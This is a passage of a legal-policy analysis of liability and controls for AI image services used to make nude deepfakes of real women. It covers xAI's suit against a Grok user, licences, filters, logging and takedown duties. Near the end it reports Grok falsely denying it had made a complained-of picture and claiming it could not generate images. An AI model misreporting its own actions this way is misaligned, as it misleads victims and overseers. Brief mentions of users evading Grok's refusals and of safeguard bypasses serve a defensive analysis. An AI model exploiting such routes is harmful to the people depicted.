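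Both readings can be right. The request to keep Harwood off Grok looks like ordinary enforcement. The demand for an indemnity looks more like preparation for other lawsuits, and so does xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, 2026). One man facing criminal charges probably can't pay for litigation on this scale, so a favourable ruling is probably worth more to xAI than his money. If he never responds, xAI could win by default without anyone arguing that the clause is unfair, and other judges would have little reason to follow such a ruling.

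xAI still has to show that Harwood agreed to the terms. In August it failed to show this in Skaggs's case, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports.

The indemnity may also cover less than it appears to. In Ethyl v. Daniel Construction (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that one party has to pay for the other's negligence only if the contract specifically states this. xAI's clause mentions privacy violations and harm from generated content, but not xAI's own negligence. If Texas law governs the terms and a victim won damages because Grok's safeguards were inadequate, xAI probably could not recover those damages from Harwood.

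The complaint could even help people suing xAI. According to Deepfake Watch, xAI stresses that Grok repeatedly refused Harwood. The plaintiffs' lawyers will ask why xAI didn't close his accounts sooner after so many refusals. xAI's best answer is presumably that he allegedly used false identities, but it will then have to explain how it checks users' identities.

### What a ban on misuse proves

xAI's policy forbids "Undressing or nudifying real persons". A ban like this has real value. It gives the company a reason to close an account that the customer will find hard to dispute, and it is some evidence that the company did not encourage the misuse, as Cox's warnings to its subscribers were.

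A ban in the terms of service also shows that the company foresaw the harm, because companies don't forbid what they think cannot happen. The German study of criminal liability treats bans on abuse imagery as possible evidence of such foresight. In an American negligence case, the women must prove foresight as part of their claim. xAI could hardly tell a jury that it did not foresee people using Grok to undress real people.

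Deleting the ban would not solve this problem. Since the Grok scandal, a host has foreseen the misuse even if its terms don't mention it, and leaving out the ban removes its best reason for closing accounts. A vague ban on "illegal use" is not much better, because a customer can dispute what was illegal and where.

A company may also worry that tightening its terms after an incident will look like an admission of fault. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use later precautions to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. One exception is that if the company argues a precaution was impossible, the plaintiff may show that the company later took it. The rule doesn't cover bans that were already in the terms before the incident.

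How a company enforces its ban matters more than how the ban is worded. A host that forbids sexual pictures of real people, tests for them and closes accounts can use the ban as evidence of care. A host that has the same ban but has never closed an account has admitted that it knew about the danger and shown that it did nothing. A state could also use the unenforced ban to support a deception claim, so a host that can't reliably recognise real people should not tell customers that it blocks sexual pictures of them.

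### Licences on published weights

Developers of open-weight models cannot close anyone's account, so some forbid certain uses in the licence. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion and Meta's licences for its Llama models do this, and they also require people who share the model, or an altered version of it, to pass the terms on.

Whether such a ban binds a later holder depends on how the licence works. As a contract, the licence binds only those who agree to it. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the terms packed with a telephone directory on disk against the man who bought it. But the judge added that the contract would not affect someone who found a copy in the street.

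In the example, the modifier would be bound if he had to accept the licence before downloading the weights. He could then upload the altered version without the licence, and the Dutch host, which downloaded that version, could say it never saw or accepted the terms. The modifier would have broken his promise to pass the terms on, but the developer would have to find him before it could sue.

Copyright would reach further, because it binds people who never agreed to any terms. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US federal appeals court held that violating the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But a developer would first have to show that copyright protects model weights, which is uncertain because copyright protects human creativity and an automated process sets the weights.

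The ban must also be a condition of the permission to copy, not a separate promise. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that World of Warcraft players who used forbidden software to play for them had broken a promise to Blizzard but had not infringed its copyright. A ban on making sexual images could fail in the same way, because the objection is to the images rather than to copying the model.

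No court appears to have enforced a ban on misuse in a model licence. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a related dispute over data. In November 2025 the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi, an AI company, for allegedly using Fastcase's licensed database to train and run a commercial product. The case may depend on what terms such as "internal research" allow. A ruling would help show how judges interpret limits on use in AI, but because Alexi signed its licence, the case won't settle whether licence terms bind someone who downloads a model without signing anything.

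So far, the sites that distribute models have done more than judges to enforce licences. Civitai, for example, acted when Stability AI changed its rules. A developer that sued would also have to prove its own loss, which might be small even if the women's loss was large. The women normally can't enforce a licence. A developer could change that by adding a clause that lets anyone shown in a forbidden image enforce the ban, and English law, among others, would generally respect it. But few companies will want to give more people the right to sue, even if someone else would be the defendant.

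The women could still use the licence as evidence in their own case, even if it never bound the host. If the host's staff read the developer's warning about sexual images of real people before they put the altered model online, that helps show what the host knew.

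## Choosing access controls and handling complaints

A ban in the host's terms doesn't stop the Englishman from typing his request. The host needs software that detects and blocks the request, and someone to deal with him if he keeps trying. But every such control also affects what the host can later claim not to have known, so some companies conclude they are better off without any.

### Identity and age checks

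Only the app deals with the Englishman directly, so only the app can ask who he is. Checking names deters some people from making sexual pictures of a colleague, and it helps a victim's lawyers find those who make them anyway. It adds little to what the law treats the app as knowing, because a name doesn't show what the customer will ask for.

The app also ends up holding identity documents, which thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users from one of its contractors. People have good reason not to show identification before asking a model about an abortion or a violent husband.

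An age check can be less intrusive, since a separate company can do it and tell the app only whether the customer is an adult. The app needs one for its British customers. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks, and a further £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information. A New York bill on chatbots for minors, which still needed the governor's approval in June, would let the state's attorney general decide how services verify age. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, a business group warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from tools they increasingly need.

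Learning a customer's age, unlike learning his name, can mean that the app's operator knows it is serving a minor. If an age check shows that he is 15, the operator can't later claim that it took him for an adult.

### Approving API customers

A host can't question the people a relay serves, but before granting access it can ask the relay which apps it supplies, try them, and require notice of new ones. Trying an app for ten minutes would reveal a feature such as an "undress" button. These checks are slow, though, and they favour established companies over students or volunteer projects with no business to describe.

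A host that requires approval learns a good deal about its customers' purposes. If the relay's application mentioned an undressing app and the host accepted it, the women have a document showing that the host knew. If the relay lied, the host has evidence that it took care. A host that never reads the applications it collects gets little benefit from them, and a plaintiff will still argue that it knew what they contained.

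### Laws on verifying customers

No general American law requires companies that sell cloud computing or API access to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a duty for cloud infrastructure. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the policy database AGORA, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted. The rule was aimed at foreign customers and the training of large models, so it would have done little about an app that makes pictures with an existing model.

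The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants compulsory screening of customers who develop AI and planned to call for it again in December, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

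Companies do have narrower duties that are hard to meet without knowing who is buying. US law bars American companies from serving people on sanctions lists, and they can owe civil penalties even if they didn't recognise the customer. A supplier may also need an export licence if it knows that its chips will train AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

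On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, after another company reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long treated remote access to software as outside export controls, so the order's legal basis was open to challenge. The order did not bind other API sellers, but it showed them that a company can't exclude a group of customers unless it can identify them.

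The EU has no general verification duty for API sellers either. The nearest equivalent is the Digital Services Act's requirement that online marketplaces collect traders' names and contact details before letting them sell to consumers.

### Keys and rate limits

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request. If the relay uses a separate key for each app, the host can switch off one app without affecting the others. The relay can also attach a random code for each end user, so that the host can block a single user without learning their name.

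A rate limit caps the number of requests a key can make in a given time. It reduces the damage from a stolen key and slows mass production. It would not have stopped someone from making 80 pictures, since an advertising designer might make that many in an afternoon. The host learns almost nothing private from counting requests, so it also gains almost no knowledge of wrongdoing.

### Filters

The host, the relay and the app can each filter both prompts and generated images. Filtering the images is more important because an innocent-sounding prompt can produce a nude.

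The main drawback is wrong flags. Suppose the host handles a million requests a month, and 1,000 of them seek sexual pictures of real people. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so about eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. Customers can tolerate that if the filter only blocks a picture, but not if it closes their account or shows the picture to an employee.

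For the same reason, one automatic flag is weak evidence that the host knew anything, but twenty flags on one account are strong evidence once an employee has confirmed them. American hosts face little legal risk from customers they block by mistake, because a separate clause of Section 230 protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith.

Whether a company filters by choice or on government orders can matter in an American criminal trial, because the Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which it had accused of doing too little to block child abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn, in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), argues that the settlement endangers prosecutions, because a company that searches on the government's orders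 may count as its agent, and defendants can then try to exclude what it found. The headline's claim that offenders "will walk free" is too strong, since judges sometimes admit such evidence anyway, but the problem is real for any law that makes filters compulsory.

### The same model through two interfaces

An app's developers may assume that the API includes their supplier's filters. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers are equally restricted on its consumer website and through its API. During one week in October 2025, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 the same 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects through both routes. Judges then decided which of the two answers to each statement was more moderated, for example by being more evasive or carrying more warnings. The table shows how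 many of the 100 pairs were judged more moderated on each route. In the remaining pairs, the judge saw no difference.

| Judge | Gemini website stricter | Gemini API stricter | ChatGPT website stricter | ChatGPT API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The evidence does not fully support the team's conclusion that the websites are consistently stricter than the APIs. The two human annotators, both authors of the study, saw a difference in only 14 of 200 pairs. GPT-4o's ratings of Gemini split 18 to 9, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight if the website and API were equally strict. Claude's ratings showed a much larger gap, but they matched the humans' ratings of ChatGPT's moderation in only 14% of pairs. A separate classifier, which rated each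 answer by itself, scored ChatGPT's website as far stricter than its API (86% of answers moderated against 26%) but Gemini's website as less strict than its API (78% against 89%).

The study also covers text, not pictures, and both models are now old. Still, an app can't tell from a supplier's website what its own connection to that supplier will block. It should send forbidden requests through that connection, using AI-generated faces of adults, repeat the test whenever the model changes, and keep the results. The adequacy of a provider's safeguards matters under the EU's nudification ban, and it is hard to show that a filter is adequate without having tested it.

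### Logs, and the argument for keeping none

A log may record every prompt and image, or only the time, API key and model used. It lets a company trace a complaint to a customer, but doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Some of the arrests over abuse material made with Grok followed reports by X, according to Techdirt.

Logs also put other users' privacy at risk. In May 2025 the judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted more than four months.

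Some operators argue that keeping no records is safer because a company can't know what it never sees. They are partly right, since many of the wrongs the women could allege require knowledge. Neither the United States nor the EU imposes a general duty to keep users' prompts, and European data protection law discourages companies from storing personal data they don't need. A host has a good answer to an accusation of wilful blindness if it stopped logging before anyone complained, did so for every customer, and still runs a filter that checks pictures without storing them.

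The policy doesn't protect a host from rules that apply regardless of what the host knows, such as Minnesota's. In a negligence case, it may count against the host if the host had no other way to find a customer who was abusing the service. Not knowing about infringement also helps less in copyright cases since Cox, because a provider can now know about it and still win.

American courts also require a host to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the host destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the host. So a host that normally erases prompts after 24 hours has to stop erasing an account's prompts once one of the women threatens to sue over that account.

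### The case for private, unrestricted access

Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse requests or store conversations. A security researcher may need an explanation of malicious code, and a novelist may need to write a convincing murderer. Someone with an addiction may ask a model questions they would not ask a doctor, but only if nobody keeps the conversation. Lipphardt and colleagues had a smaller problem of this kind in their research on filters. They wanted to use Gemini as another judge, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds.

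These people lose most from a service that requires names, stores every prompt and refuses dark subjects. Hardly any of them need to make nude images from photographs of real people. A host could therefore offer a text model that doesn't refuse requests, store no conversations, and strictly filter edits to photographs of people.

That compromise does nothing about the false accusation against one of the women. A request for a libel can look exactly like a request for crime fiction, and no filter can determine whether she committed the crime. A good complaint procedure would help her more.

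### Suspending repeat offenders

The app can suspend the Englishman, the relay can suspend the app, and the host can suspend the relay. Suspending the relay would also cut off thousands of people who did nothing wrong, so the host should first give the relay a short deadline, perhaps a day, to identify the app and have it deal with the user. Anyone suspended should be able to ask an employee to review the decision, because filters are often wrong.

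Suspending a customer proves that the company knew about them. If someone opens a new account with the same payment card the next day, the company will have trouble explaining why it didn't notice. It can recognise the card from a code that the payment processor supplies, without storing the card number.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms that publish users' content must suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal material, after warning them. The rule exempts small companies and doesn't cover pictures that a service delivers privately.

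### Handling a complaint

If the Englishman posts his pictures on a social network and in the app's public gallery, and the women find them, the deadline depends on the kind of complaint the service receives.

| What the service receives | Deadline | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| A valid request under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | Remove the image and known identical copies |
| Knowledge of apparent child abuse imagery (US) | As soon as reasonably possible | Report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
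| A notice under the EU's Digital Services Act | No fixed number of hours, but a timely decision | Confirm receipt, decide, and inform both the complainant and the uploader |
| An order from an EU court or authority | As the order states | Tell the authority what it did, without undue delay |

#### The 48-hour duty

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026. The woman, or someone acting for her, has to sign a request that identifies the picture, states that she did not consent to its publication, and gives her contact details. In its guidance, the FTC reminds platforms that she doesn't need an account. It also recommends numbering each request and using hashes to stop a removed picture from being posted again. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which lets a service recognise a copy without keeping the picture.

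The Act covers only services that serve the public. According to the definition reprinted by CustomsMobile, the service must also either primarily provide a forum for users' content or publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. Broadband providers and email are exempt.

The social network is clearly covered. The app probably is too if its business is digitally undressing people, but this is less certain if it is a general image app with a small gallery. The host and the relay can argue that they sell to businesses and don't serve the public. The repository is probably covered as a forum, but its duty would apply to sample pictures on a model's page, not to the weights.

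The FTC reads the removal duty broadly enough to cover nudification sites. The day after the duty took effect, it warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools, according to its announcement. Its template letter (FTC, 2026) says that staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is covered and has no removal process, but that this is not a formal determination. The letter asks for a reply within 48 hours. A company could object that a picture it sends privately to one customer hasn't been published on its platform, and no court seems to have ruled on that argument.

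Each violation can cost up to $53,088. If the app ignored valid requests about all 80 pictures and the FTC counted each one separately, the maximum would be about $4.2 million. The women can't sue under this part of the Act, but they can report the app to the FTC, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). There appear to be no reports so far of an FTC lawsuit over the removal duty. The Justice Department has seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

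The Act also protects platforms that remove a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. This makes removal the legally safer choice, and a politician could take advantage of that to get an embarrassing picture removed.

#### Child abuse material

US law doesn't require services to search for child abuse imagery, but a service that knowingly fails to report it can be fined up to $600,000 for a first offence, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. The reporting duty covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which may include a relay or an inference host. Employees handling a complaint should not forward the image to colleagues or ask the complainant to send another copy.

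British rules are getting stricter. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, it announced stronger requirements on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that these requirements cover AI-generated material but describes them as proposed, so operators should check which are in force.

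#### Notices in the EU

A German woman's notice to the app should give the picture's exact URL, explain why the picture is illegal, and include her name, her email address and a statement that she is acting in good faith. People reporting child abuse imagery can leave out their names. The Act sets no fixed deadline for a decision, but a realistic nude and a clear statement that she never agreed to it leave little to investigate, so a service that takes weeks to decide risks losing its hosting exemption.

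#### Keeping the evidence

A company can remove a picture from view without destroying the evidence. It should save the account details, the times, the prompt if it has it, and a hash of the picture, and let only a few employees see them. European data protection law allows companies to keep data they need for a legal claim. Child abuse imagery needs different handling because possessing it can be a crime. A company that reports it in the United States must keep it for a year, while a company elsewhere should ask the police before keeping a copy.

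An adult victim should save the web address and a screenshot before she complains, since a prompt removal may also remove her evidence.

### What a relay without records can do

A relay that stores no prompts or pictures still has to bill its customers, so it knows which app used which model and roughly when. If a woman complains to the relay and sends it the picture, and the host's records show when the picture was made and under which key, the relay can identify the app. It can then require the app to suspend the user, and close the app's key if the app does not.

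The relay can also run a filter in memory and discard each picture after checking it. It could keep hashes of reported pictures to block copies, but if the Englishman makes a new picture of the same woman, it will have a different hash. After a complaint, the relay can start keeping records for that one account, if its terms allow this.

An order under the Digital Services Act may cover only information that a company has already collected for its service. A relay that receives such an order must still reply, even if only to say that it has no records.

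### Restrictions that leave a way round

xAI's restriction of 8 January limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users. A payment card helps to identify an abuser, but it doesn't keep him from making the pictures, and the company now earns money from him. The plaintiffs in the California class action accuse xAI of deciding to "further exploit the women victimized by the trend", as Hendrix reports.

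The restriction also left Grok's separate app and website open. A company with several interfaces can avoid this by putting the filter where the model runs, since every request has to go there. In the longer chain, the host runs the model. A filter in the app alone would not cover requests from the relay's other customers.

The lead plaintiff in the class action also complained about her picture, which showed her in a revealing bikini. She alleges that X refused to remove it. She then complained to Grok, and its reply included a denial that it had made the picture, a claim that it couldn't generate images, and an apology. The picture stayed up for three days, and more than a hundred people saw it. The 48-hour duty probably wouldn't have helped her even if it had been in force, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual acts, not swimwear.

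A chatbot's statements about what it has done are unreliable, and a false denial could embarrass the company in court. The Digital Services Act also requires online intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. A chatbot can still ask for the picture's web address and the woman's contact details, as long as it passes them to an employee who can take the picture down.
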